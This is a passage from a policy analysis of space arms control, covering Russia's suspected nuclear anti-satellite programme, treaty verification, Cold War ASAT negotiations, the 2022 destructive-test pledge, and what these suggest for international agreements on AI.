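The current dispute is about a nuclear weapon that would stay in orbit and destroy satellites. In February 2022 Russia launched Cosmos 2553 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the only other satellites there were eleven defunct ones. An analyst told the outlet that the orbit would suit a radar satellite and possibly also tests for a nuclear weapon. Russia said it was testing equipment under high radiation. The US government found this implausible, according to the German research institute SWP (2025), because the radiation at that height, though strong, was not strong enough to justify such tests.

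SWP reports a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not itself a working weapon, but considers it certain that Russia has a nuclear anti-satellite programme. The satellite has probably stopped working, since radar data showed it tumbling during 2024, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025). On McNamara's reasoning, developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon and testing its parts without a warhead would be legal. Only placing the finished weapon in orbit would clearly break Article IV.

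In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Their draft resolution also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, which would have closed the gap that McNamara had left open. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft on 24 April. Russia had wanted a ban on all weapons in space, but an amendment to that effect did not get enough votes.

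On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported Western intelligence warnings about a Russian satellite called Sputnik-S. According to the warnings, Russia had built it years earlier with a nuclear explosive on board, stored it near Moscow, and could launch it within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, found that the journalists variously wrote that Russia "could" launch, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. The original warnings may have been more careful, but readers can't tell from the reporting how likely the analysts thought a launch was or how confident they were.

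Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded propaganda, and German officials would not confirm them, according to Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*. In *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, Cole (2026) quotes Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, who told Newsweek that he saw no evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit. Four days before the reports, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States had agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention space.

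If the reports are right, the reasoning of 1966 no longer holds. It assumed that one bomb in orbit could not upset the balance, because missiles could already hit the city it was meant for. But one bomb might now disable most of the satellites in low orbit. Porteous cites a Pentagon study which found that a single low-yield explosion at high altitude could, within weeks to months, disable every satellite there that lacks special protection against radiation. About 15,800 working satellites are in orbit today, roughly nine in ten of them in low orbit. Stein thinks Russia wants the option because the United States is planning missile defences in space and because commercial networks such as Starlink now help armies fight. The effects would be indiscriminate, and Russia would lose its own satellites as well.

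The United States was also least sure of finding a single weapon. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, Danagoulian (2025) proposes a way to look for one. Fast protons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field strike anything in an orbit like that of Cosmos 2553. If they hit the heavy uranium casing of a thermonuclear weapon, they knock out neutrons. A detector on a small satellite 4 kilometres away could pick out neutrons coming from the direction of the suspect satellite.

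The expected number of detections, *c*, after *t* hours is

*c* = (*Y*/6) × *t* × *A*/(4π*d*²) × ε*p*

*Y* is the number of neutrons the weapon gives off in six hours, about 91 billion. The fraction *A*/(4π*d*²) is the share that reaches a detector of area *A* at distance *d*. The detector's efficiency, ε, is the share of those neutrons it registers while recording, 0.54%, and *p* is the share of time it can record, 77%. With these values, about seven neutrons an hour would reach the detector, and it would take about a week to register five. The chance of registering at least one in that time is 99%. In simulations, background neutrons produced almost no false detections.

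Danagoulian chose 4 kilometres because the United States, Russia and China have flown satellites about that close to each other's without causing a serious crisis. The method is still a computer model, and it depends on the intense proton radiation found near that orbit. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) explores having the inspector supply its own radiation instead. With either method, a government would still have to persuade others to believe its data. The Secure World Foundation (2026) and two other organisations held a meeting of experts on this problem in May 2026. Their report advises against renegotiating the treaty and recommends several layers of checks instead. In November the same organisations published another report, whose options, as Cotterell summarises them, include joint tests of detection methods, rules for handling disputed evidence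 and voluntary inspections before launch.

### How spy satellites became protected

The Soviet Union at first objected to spy satellites. The first successful American series, CORONA, began operating in August 1960, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane three months earlier. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a set of UN principles that would have made gathering intelligence from space illegitimate. It was already flying its own photographic satellites, and it dropped the demand in 1963.

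Tolerating each other's spy satellites suited both the United States and the Soviet Union, but for several years this tolerance was unspoken. The United States wanted to protect its satellites without discussing them. In the CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, from the early 1960s, officials warned that a provision in their own government's disarmament proposal would affect the reconnaissance programme. A ban on orbital weapons that did not include inspections avoided that problem. The Outer Space Treaty does not mention reconnaissance, and both countries continued to use spy satellites.

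The two governments made this tolerance a legal obligation in May 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Under both, each side would verify compliance with its own monitoring tools, known as national technical means. Each promised not to interfere with the other's, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. The texts don't mention satellites, but *A Security Regime for Outer Space* (West and Doucet, 2022) explains that governments and experts widely understood the phrase "national technical means" to include reconnaissance satellites.

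The second promise was important because even an unharmed satellite is of little use if the other side covers its missiles. But it did not require either side to change its existing methods of construction or repair. The first promise protected satellites only while they were checking compliance with the agreement. It also did not stop either country from owning weapons that could destroy them, and the Soviet interceptor entered service six years later.

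### What protection remains after New START

Later nuclear treaties repeated the two promises, but the promises ended as the treaties did. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, which contained both promises, was the last of these treaties to lapse.

One bilateral rule survives in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The rule forbids each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, and the treaty renews every five years unless one party gives notice. But the rule applies only to monitoring of the test limit, and the treaty does not forbid concealment. The rule arguably covers a satellite that photographs test sites, but probably not one that only counts missile submarines.

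General international law also offers some protection. The UN Charter restricts the use of force, and the Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult before activities that might harmfully interfere with another party's peaceful activities in space. Neither clearly forbids dazzling a satellite's camera for a few minutes or hiding a missile under a roof. China was never a party to the US–Soviet agreements, so it never promised not to interfere with American satellites.

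Spy satellites are therefore protected mostly as they were in the 1960s, by each side's wish to keep its own. That may be enough in peacetime, because both countries would lose a lot if attacks on satellites became normal. This protection is less reassuring for commercial satellites, which now take many of the pictures that governments and journalists use. The old rules protected a state's own monitoring tools, but it was never clear whether they covered a company's. According to Stein, Russian military writers already describe the American imaging companies Maxar and Planet as legitimate targets because they provide battlefield intelligence.

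### The treaty as a model for AI

Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, proposed the Outer Space Treaty as a model for cooperation on AI. According to Quartz, Harding argued that the superpowers reached the treaty when the world was at least as dangerous as it is now. Harding also argued that they kept it short by limiting it to what they could agree on, so that a framework was in place before anyone landed on the Moon.

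The political part of this comparison is persuasive. The superpowers were bitter rivals when they signed the treaty during the Vietnam War, so today's rivalry between the United States and China does not rule out an agreement on AI. An AI accident or loss of control could also harm both countries, much as Starfish Prime damaged satellites regardless of who owned them.

Most of the conditions that made the 1967 ban easy to accept are missing for AI. Orbital bombs were expensive and worse than missiles, while governments expect AI to be useful across their armed forces and economies. The timing is also less favourable, because algorithms are already everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s, as Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz. Governments could still ban uses of AI that nobody has yet adopted, but it is too late for an early ban on the technology as a whole.

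The third condition, confidence in national intelligence, holds only in part. Satellites can find the large data centres where companies train advanced models, as they once found launch sites, but it is much harder to see what a model is for. Vaynman and Volpe expect any signs of military use to lie deep in the source code, where no satellite can find them. American officials in 1966 could also tolerate missing one bomb, because a useful force would have needed many. With AI, a single missed violation might matter a great deal, because a state that secretly trained or stole one dangerous model could easily copy it.

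This makes the treaty a better guide to banning specific uses of AI than to regulating AI in general. A promising candidate for a ban would be a use that military planners already think is dangerous or of little value, and that would be hard to hide at any scale large enough to matter.

The short text Harding argues for also has a drawback. Khan argued that governments would need a body able to adjust the rules as AI changed, because the first rules would probably be wrong or go out of date. The history of Article IV supports Khan's argument. The treaty created no body to decide whether a partial orbit counts as an orbit, so the Johnson administration decided for itself in 1967. In 2024 the question of developing orbital weapons went to the Security Council, where the accused state had a veto.

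## The failed attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons

The Outer Space Treaty left states free to build non-nuclear weapons that attack satellites, and no later treaty has banned them. The United States and the Soviet Union probably came closest to a ban in 1979, when their negotiators were working on a joint text.

### The talks of 1978 and 1979

Both superpowers had built anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons long before they discussed banning them. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, dates the first test to 1959, when an American missile fired from a bomber passed within 20 miles of a satellite. The US Army and Air Force later kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands. The Soviet Union tested its own interceptor from 1968 to 1971, but American officials saw little need to respond until a new series of Soviet tests began in 1976. In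 March 1977 President Jimmy Carter suggested that neither country arm its satellites or destroy the other's observation satellites. The Pentagon announced the same month that it was speeding up its military space programmes.

The two countries had already promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. But when the talks opened, The Press (1978), a New Zealand newspaper, pointed out that most military satellites fell outside that promise and would make obvious targets. Carter's officials also worried about SALT II, the treaty on long-range missiles and bombers they were then negotiating, because verifying it would require satellites. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's adviser Shulman (1977), records that Vance told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the issue would have a significant bearing on ratification.

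The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early the next year and in Vienna from April to June 1979. Senior American officials had agreed beforehand on a framework that would ban the use of anti-satellite weapons and their testing in space. The framework would still let each side test equipment for jamming satellites, and it would ban jamming itself only in peacetime, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*.

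In Vienna the two sides exchanged draft texts on 16 May. The next day Vance told Dobrynin that the talks were making progress, and raised the possibility of an agreement in time for the coming summit. Vance thought the hardest remaining issue might be a Soviet proposal on "hostile acts". The Americans understood it to mean that either side could damage or destroy a satellite without breaking the agreement, simply by claiming to be the target of a hostile act. Vance objected that this would make the agreement hollow, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. The United States offered to reaffirm the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and to add procedures for consultation, amendment and withdrawal. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* (1979) records that the United States had already suggested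 such procedures on 4 May, but that the Soviet delegation did not agree that they made an exception for hostile acts unnecessary.

The Vienna round ended on 15 June, when both delegations felt they could go no further without consulting their governments. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II three days later. The negotiators had agreed that either side could propose another round, but neither did after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December.

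### The quarrel over the Space Shuttle

The United States was then building the Space Shuttle, a reusable crewed spacecraft that first flew in 1981. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put it on the list of banned anti-satellite systems. The Americans considered it civilian and refused. On 30 May 1979, two weeks after Vance's hopeful message, the White House insisted in a memo quoted by Vaynman and Volpe that the shuttle would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect". American officials struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check this.

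The Soviet Union feared that the US space shuttle could attack its satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The shuttle would have been an expensive and conspicuous anti-satellite weapon, limited to low orbits, but it could reach and handle satellites. In 1984 shuttle crews repaired one satellite in orbit and brought two others back to Earth.

American officials had similar suspicions about Soviet spacecraft. In 1982 the CIA concluded that the planned Mir space station would give the Soviet military cover for weapons research, including work on anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration worried that Soviet craft could destroy American ones while appearing to dock with them.

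### Soviet proposals and American refusals

In 1981 the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations that would have banned weapons of any kind in orbit, including on "piloted space vessels of multiple use", a phrase that fits the US space shuttle. The draft would have ruled out missile defences in space. But *ASAT Arms Control* points out that the Soviet Union and the United States could have kept anti-satellite weapons launched from the ground or from aircraft.

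A second Soviet draft, in 1983, went much further and called on states to destroy their existing anti-satellite weapons and stop testing new ones. It also banned military uses of crewed spacecraft, which the United States was unlikely to accept because the shuttle carried its spy satellites into orbit. The draft did not define an anti-satellite system, so it was unclear whether it covered Soviet missile-defence interceptors that might also be able to hit satellites.

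President Ronald Reagan's administration declined to negotiate on either draft. Congress demanded an explanation, and in March 1984 the administration sent it a report that described two problems with verification. Some systems that states had developed for other missions could also attack satellites, which made it "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. Inspections might help in principle, but the administration thought the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". Vaynman and Volpe treat the report as some of their best evidence, because officials themselves described both the detection problem and the disclosure problem.

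Reagan's covering letter (Reagan Library 1984) also mentions an obstacle that inspections could not have removed. He wrote that Soviet reconnaissance and targeting satellites were undermining conventional and nuclear deterrence. The United States would want to destroy those satellites if war came, and it needed its own anti-satellite weapon to do so.

In June 1984 the Soviet Union offered talks in Vienna that September, with a moratorium on testing from the day they opened. The Americans would not accept the moratorium and also wanted to discuss nuclear missiles, and the meeting never took place. Meanwhile, Congress restricted American tests. By March 1986 the White House was asking Congress to lift a ban on testing, arguing that the American weapon would offset a Soviet monopoly, according to the Reagan Library (1986).

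### Why the Cold War efforts failed

Some scholars attribute the failure to the end of détente, the period of easier relations that lasted until the invasion of Afghanistan. This explains why the talks did not resume in 1980, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the dispute over what counted as a weapon had stalled them well before the invasion. The two governments could still sign SALT II in June 1979 because missiles were easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. Later history also supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument, since another attempt to limit anti-satellite weapons failed between 1987 and 1989, even though relations improved greatly in the late 1980s and the superpowers agreed on elaborate inspections of missiles.

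American interest in missile defence better explains the failure to agree a ban in the Reagan years. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Many of the same technologies could destroy satellites. In *Review Essay 124*, a review of Aaron Bateman's history of SDI, Savranskaya (2025) writes that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov repeatedly appealed for a ban and halted Soviet tests. The appeals failed largely because anti-satellite weapons were integral to SDI. But SDI did not exist in 1979, and Savranskaya attributes the failure of Carter's effort to disagreements over verification.

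Vaynman and Volpe think that changes in the technology during the 1970s made verification an insurmountable problem in every round of negotiations. This seems too strong for 1979. In his message, Vance described the two sides as getting closer on which space objects an agreement would cover, and the issue he called hardest was a legal exception. He was trying to encourage the Soviet side, so he may have been too optimistic, but his message suggests that the negotiation was not hopeless. Vaynman and Volpe also count 1981–82 as a failed negotiation, although the United States had refused to negotiate on the Soviet draft.

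The two weapons programmes were also at different stages. American officials considered the Soviet interceptor operational, while the potentially more capable American weapon was still untested. A short moratorium would have suited the United States, which could have continued its research on the ground while the Soviet Union stopped testing in space. But a permanent ban on testing might have left the United States permanently behind the Soviet Union.

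Verification was probably the main difficulty under Carter, though it might not have prevented a limited agreement. Under Reagan, the United States had reasons to reject even a ban it could verify.

### The Russian–Chinese draft treaty

In February 2008 Russia and China presented a new draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that makes decisions by consensus. They revised it in 2014. Under the treaty, states would promise not to place weapons in space and not to threaten or use force against objects there.

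The 2008 text defined a weapon in space as a device there "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, on Earth or in the atmosphere, or to harm people or the environment they depend on. The 2014 text dropped the word "specially", but the definition still depended on what the device was for.

Like the Soviet draft of 1981, the Chinese-Russian draft treaty left out missiles launched from the ground, such as the one China had used to destroy its own satellite in January 2007. The United States objected that the treaty would let China and Russia keep the anti-satellite weapons they were developing. A state could also build orbital weapons and store them on the ground, ready for launch. The draft contained no means of verification, though it allowed for some to be added later.

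Russia and China replied that the proposed treaty's ban on using force would cover an attack from the ground. This is true, but the ban would not stop a country from testing and stockpiling ground-launched missiles. They also argued that verification technology was difficult and expensive, and that states could negotiate a protocol once the treaty existed. The United States had accepted the Outer Space Treaty without a right to inspect satellites, though that treaty banned a weapon neither superpower much wanted. The American objections were not purely technical either, since the George W. Bush administration had declared in 2006 that it would oppose new legal limits on American use of space.

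Extending the draft to missiles on the ground would make it fairer but harder to verify. States would have to monitor missile launches around the world to verify even a ban on destructive tests. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Verifying compliance constructs to constrain counterspace capabilities* (2024), only the United States has a global system for detecting launches, and no state has a complete picture of what is happening in orbit. A 2024 paper from the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit research company, is more hopeful. It argues that new technologies have helped to make verification an obstacle that states can overcome, but accepts that political tension could hold up serious talks for years.

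### A satellite that repairs other satellites

Better sensors would not necessarily solve the problem of definition, because a satellite built to extend the lives of others carries equipment that could also be used to attack them. It needs cameras or radar to find its target, small engines to match the target's orbit and a way to take hold of it. In 2020 an American commercial craft, MEV-1, docked with a communications satellite that was running low on fuel and took over its steering. In 2022 a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way of working ones.

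Even if inspectors could examine a servicing craft before launch and identify all its equipment, they would not know how its operators would later use it. Finding explosives would show that it was a weapon, but a craft without them could still push a working satellite out of position or break its antenna with the arm it uses for repairs. Checking the software would not rule this out either, since operators can send new commands after launch.

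Under the Russian–Chinese definition, the craft would not be a weapon if its makers had built it for repairs. A definition based on what the craft could do would ban the servicing industry. Converting a servicing craft into a weapon may also be quick. The United States has no acknowledged programme for weapons that attack from orbit, but it has tested close approaches for inspection and servicing, and the Secure World Foundation (2025) judges that it could develop such a weapon in a short time.

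However, other states can see much of what the craft does in orbit. They can ask whether its operators announced the approach, whether the target's owner agreed to it and how close the craft came. West and Doucet analysed 56 arms control agreements on other weapons and found that most combine restrictions on hardware with rules about behaviour. They recommend both for space.

### The European Union's code of conduct

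The European Union tried the behavioural approach. Its draft code of conduct, first published in December 2008, asked states to avoid damaging satellites, limit debris, and notify each other of launches and risky manoeuvres. The code was voluntary and did not define a space weapon, so it avoided the two problems that had most hindered the draft treaties.

It failed anyway, partly because of how the EU developed it. European officials wrote the first draft among themselves and then asked other countries to support it. Many governments, especially in the developing world, felt they were commenting on a European text when they should have been helping to write it. The EU held consultations in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg in 2013 and 2014, but outside the UN and without a UN mandate.

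In July 2015 the EU invited governments to New York for what it had called negotiations. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa jointly insisted that any negotiations have a UN mandate. The meeting became another consultation, and the EU's effort effectively ended there.

States also disagreed about the code's content. Russia and China preferred a binding treaty. The code also allowed states to damage satellites in self-defence, and some governments feared that this would legitimise fighting in space. In 1979, Vance had been willing to reaffirm the same right as an alternative to the broader Soviet exception. Although the code was voluntary, states still had not settled when an attack on a satellite would be justified.

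### UN talks and space-based interceptors in 2026

The UN General Assembly called for work on preventing an arms race in space in the early 1980s. In 2023 it set up two working groups, one on responsible behaviour, which Western governments favoured, and one on a binding agreement, which Russia favoured. A single group covering both approaches has since replaced them. Its mandate runs from 2025 to 2028, but it can only make recommendations. It meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions each year, according to nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026).

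A July session was somewhat more constructive than earlier ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. Governments still disagreed about which capabilities to regulate, how to verify limits and where to start. The group had achieved very little by the end of its second year, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Breaking Defense. West told Breaking Defense that the rival governments seemed to live in two different worlds.

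American plans for missile defence make agreement harder. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a system, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. The Space Force began awarding prototype contracts later that year. The ABM Treaty banned such interceptors, but the United States has withdrawn from it.

An orbiting interceptor would clearly be a weapon under the Russian–Chinese draft, so the United States could not accept it without giving up part of Golden Dome. An interceptor that can catch an accelerating missile might also be able to hit a satellite, which follows a predictable path. China and Russia condemned the plan in May 2025 and again called for negotiations on their draft. Golden Dome also gives them more reason to keep their ground-based missiles, which could attack the interceptors. The 1981 Soviet draft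 was a similarly poor bargain for the United States.

### Defining an "AI weapon"

Some AI programs pose the same problem as the repair satellite. A program that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will also find them for an attacker. If a treaty defined AI weapons by their purpose, the program's owner could call it defensive, but a definition based on capabilities would cover tools that companies use to protect their own networks. Vaynman and Volpe expect any signs of military use to be in the source code, but even inspectors with access to it might not know how somebody would use the system.

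A narrower definition, such as one limited to AI that can launch a nuclear weapon without human approval, has a better chance. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as approval and how to check it. They would also have to expect each government to protect its own programmes, as American officials did in 1978 by allowing for jamming and as Russia and China did in 2008 by leaving out ground-based missiles.

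## The pledge not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles

In April 2022 the United States promised to stop conducting destructive direct-ascent tests, in which a missile fired from Earth straight at a satellite breaks it apart. It asked other countries to promise the same. Earlier treaty proposals had tried to limit space weapons themselves, but the pledge rules out only this kind of test.

### Four tests and the debris they left

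Between 2007 and 2021, China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites in this way.

| Test | Altitude | Trackable pieces | Time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | 3,536 | Decades; over 2,500 pieces were still up in 2025 |
| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | About 175 | Months to years is typical at this height |
| India, March 2019 | About 300 km | 125 | 18 pieces left after nine months; some stayed up for years |
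| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | Over 1,800 | Still a danger to the space station seven months later |

The Chinese test's altitude and debris count come from Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), and the American debris count comes from the Federation of American Scientists. The American test's altitude is from *India Says Its Anti-Satellite Weapon Test Created Minimal Space Debris*, and the Russian test's is from Orbital Radar's *Anti-Satellite Weapons*. Accounts differ on all three altitudes. Trackable pieces are larger than about 10 centimetres, but much smaller ones can also wreck a satellite.

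How long debris stays in orbit depends on its altitude, because only air resistance clears it away. The thin air hundreds of kilometres up slows a fragment, and its orbit shrinks into denser air until the fragment burns up. At 865 kilometres the air is thousands of times thinner than at 250, so this takes decades instead of months.

Even a low interception throws some fragments into stretched orbits, which climb far above the point of impact and dip back towards it on every lap. The head of India's defence research agency said the debris from its test should be gone within 45 days, according to CSIS's *India Conducts Successful ASAT Test*. The satellite tracker Marco Langbroek, quoted in Main Engine Cut Off's *Mission Shakti, 9 Months Later* (2019), found that over 70% of the larger pieces were still in orbit after 45 days. Nine months after the test, nine of the 18 remaining pieces were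 climbing above 1,000 kilometres, through heights where many satellites operate.

After the Russian test, seven people aboard the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris threatened nobody. By early 2022 the debris was causing surges of close approaches to working satellites, sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to eoPortal's *Orbital Debris*. In June the station had to change course to avoid a piece of it.

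Anti-satellite tests by these four countries have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. Most of the remaining debris comes from the Chinese test.

### The American pledge and the UN vote

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the pledge on 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test that largely prompted it. Canada followed in May. On 7 December the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 77/41 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The resolution calls on all states to make the same commitment but does not bind them. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, lists the countries that voted against it as Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. India and Pakistan abstained. Of the four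 countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States has made the pledge.

Far fewer countries have made the pledge than voted for the resolution. By October 2023, 37 had made it, including the European Union's members. The latest count in Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), from November 2024, is 38 including the United States, so only one country joined in the intervening year. One reason, diplomats told Sooi, is that many developing countries lack the technical and legal expertise to judge what they would be committing to.

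### Why the pledge is so narrow

A few years earlier, the United States and its allies had stopped arguing about which objects count as weapons and begun to identify irresponsible behaviour, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. This approach avoids having to decide whether a repair satellite that could also attack is a weapon. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article, goes further and argues that a test that destroys something in orbit "needs no definition". That is nearly right, but states can still dispute what counts as a test. The United States described its 2008 interception as a way to protect people on the ground from a falling satellite. A Chinese official told Sooi that the United States could do the same again and not call it a test.

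A destructive test is also very hard to hide. Several governments and companies track debris with radars and telescopes, and US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces on the day of the Russian test. Checking compliance does not require inspecting factories or satellites, so states have little to disclose. West and Doucet suggest that being able to observe what others do can build confidence in an agreement even without formal verification.

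Russia's rival pledge is much harder to check. In 2004 Russia promised not to be the first to place weapons in space, and by October 2025, 37 countries had made that promise, almost as many as have pledged not to conduct destructive tests. But other states cannot tell whether a country is keeping the promise unless they agree on what a weapon is and can find out what that country's satellites carry. The Secure World Foundation points out that the Soviet Union had already put more than a dozen weapons in orbit by 1982, and that there is evidence Russia may have tested others since 2017. By contrast, nobody disputes that Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021.

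The United States could also begin alone, without settling the disputes that had held up treaties for decades. But any president can drop the pledge. Congress has never put it into law, though in 1985 it barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union conducted none. At a UN working group in July 2026, an American delegate listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, but did not include the pledge.

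The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not carried out such a test since 2008, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) described the pledge as confirming what had been implicit policy since then. The Federation of American Scientists also concludes that states can check their anti-satellite weapons through missile-defence tests and simulations. A missile's greatest height is roughly half its greatest range, so an interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres can reach satellites about 1,000 kilometres up. A satellite is also an easier target than a warhead, partly because it usually has no decoys. A military planner might still distrust a weapon that has never destroyed a real target.

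### Objections to the pledge

Russia and Iran complain that the pledge favours countries that have already tested. Russian diplomats said that it would leave some states without a shield while others still had a sword. The complaint is reasonable from Iran but weak from Russia, which has already tested successfully, and the same goes for China. The Chinese official whom Sooi interviewed accepted that countries with the capability have no reason to test again just to show that the technology works.

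The official worried mainly about crises, when a country under severe threat might want to destroy a satellite to show its determination. The official saw the pledge as an American attempt to take that option away. The Federation of American Scientists replies that destroying a satellite would be a poor signal, since the debris would endanger the country's own satellites and those of its friends as much as its opponent's. That argument should persuade a government in ordinary times but may not persuade one that thinks its survival is at stake. The official doubted that any pledge or treaty would restrain a country in that position.

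Critics also object that the pledge still lets countries build and deploy the missiles. The weapon China tested in 2007 has since become an operational system, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. Supporters of the pledge do not deny that it allows this. Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue*, which urges Washington to keep the pledge, explains that the pledge does not even rule out using the missiles in a war. It argues for the pledge on the grounds that a ban on testing prevents debris, which harms everyone. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests similarly let the nuclear powers keep building weapons.

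The pledge also does not cover jamming, cyberattacks or weapons that attack from orbit, and this gap has become more important. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reports that in September the United States admitted for the first time to having weapons in orbit but did not explain what they do. In late October China tried to hit a missile launched from Earth with a projectile fired from a satellite, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Neither the American weapons nor the Chinese test breaks the American pledge. The Chinese weapon was already in orbit, and its target was not a satellite.

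The Chinese test was also much harder to observe than the four earlier ones. The American commander in the Pacific said China had tried to mask it by launching another missile from the ground. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, writes that independent observers could match the satellite's path to a reported missile test on 31 October but could not confirm a link. The public learned of the test more than a month later from anonymous sources.

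Defenders answer that the pledge was only meant as a start. The UN resolution calls restraint in testing "an urgent, initial measure", according to The Diplomat's *Why an ASAT Test Ban Is Important* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists proposes extending the commitment to every test that creates debris, including those that use weapons in orbit. Violations would still be visible, but the commitment would not cover jamming and hacking, which make up most of the interference with satellites in current wars.

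Some of the opposition has little to do with the pledge itself. The Russian official Sooi interviewed said Russia voted against the resolution partly because its adversaries were promoting it. When the United States announced its pledge, it mentioned the Chinese and Russian tests but not its own or India's. Acknowledging all of them would have had no downside and might have made the pledge a little easier to accept.

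### What five years without a test can prove

No country is known to have carried out a destructive test since November 2021. Because the debris would be so hard to hide, this is good evidence that the countries that made the pledge have kept it, but much weaker evidence that the pledge is why no country has tested.

There were no such tests between 1985 and 2007 either, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, and no pledge existed then. Governments carried out four tests in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, or about one every four years. If tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next five years would be roughly one in four. Governments do not test at random, but the calculation shows that a short gap is weak evidence of the pledge's effect.

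Most of the countries that made the pledge had no such missiles to test. China, Russia and India had them but have not made the pledge, so their restraint must have other causes. They may have learned what they needed from earlier tests. China continued non-destructive interceptor tests after 2007, according to the Secure World Foundation, so the absence of debris does not mean that work on the weapons has stopped. There is no public case of a government that had a reason to destroy a satellite but decided against it because of the likely reaction, which would be better evidence that the pledge works.

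### What a similar pledge on AI could cover

The pledge was possible because these missile tests obviously harm bystanders, outsiders can see them and tell who carried them out, and countries lose little by giving them up. Few uses of AI meet all of these conditions.

One candidate is a promise not to release self-spreading malware run by AI. Such a program would copy itself from one computer to the next and use an AI model to find a way into each. Like debris, it might spread and harm neutral countries as well as the country that released it. A state might also lose fairly little by giving it up, since it could still attack chosen networks with tools it controls more closely. Intelligence agencies might disagree if they came to rely on software that finds its own way through a network.

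Outsiders could see only part of a violation. Victims would notice the damage and could often recover copies of the malware, but they might struggle to show that AI was involved if the model ran on a distant server. Banning the release of any malware that spreads without control, whether or not it uses AI, would be simpler. It would still be difficult to find out who released it. Western governments took 75 days to formally blame Russia for the Viasat attack, whereas a missile launch has an obvious place of origin. An accidental release could also look like a deliberate one.

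Another candidate is a promise never to let AI order a nuclear launch. No one disputes the potential harm, and the promise seems to require little of governments that already want humans to decide, as the United States and China have both said they do. It would be harder to make for a country that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they could respond, because that country might see an automatic system as its best deterrent.

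Other countries couldn't see whether this promise was being kept, because the software would be inside some of the most secret systems a country has, and a missile launched by a machine looks the same from outside as one launched on a president's order. The line between human and machine control also blurs once AI recommends the response. A president who has five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control, but may not be making much of a decision. The promise could still be worth making as a policy to guide a country's own officers and engineers. Bugos lists unilateral declarations among the measures governments could achieve within about five years.

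Both AI promises would also have to hold during a war, when breaking them would be most tempting. The missile pledge is less demanding because it covers only tests.

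## The United Nations norms for state behaviour in cyberspace

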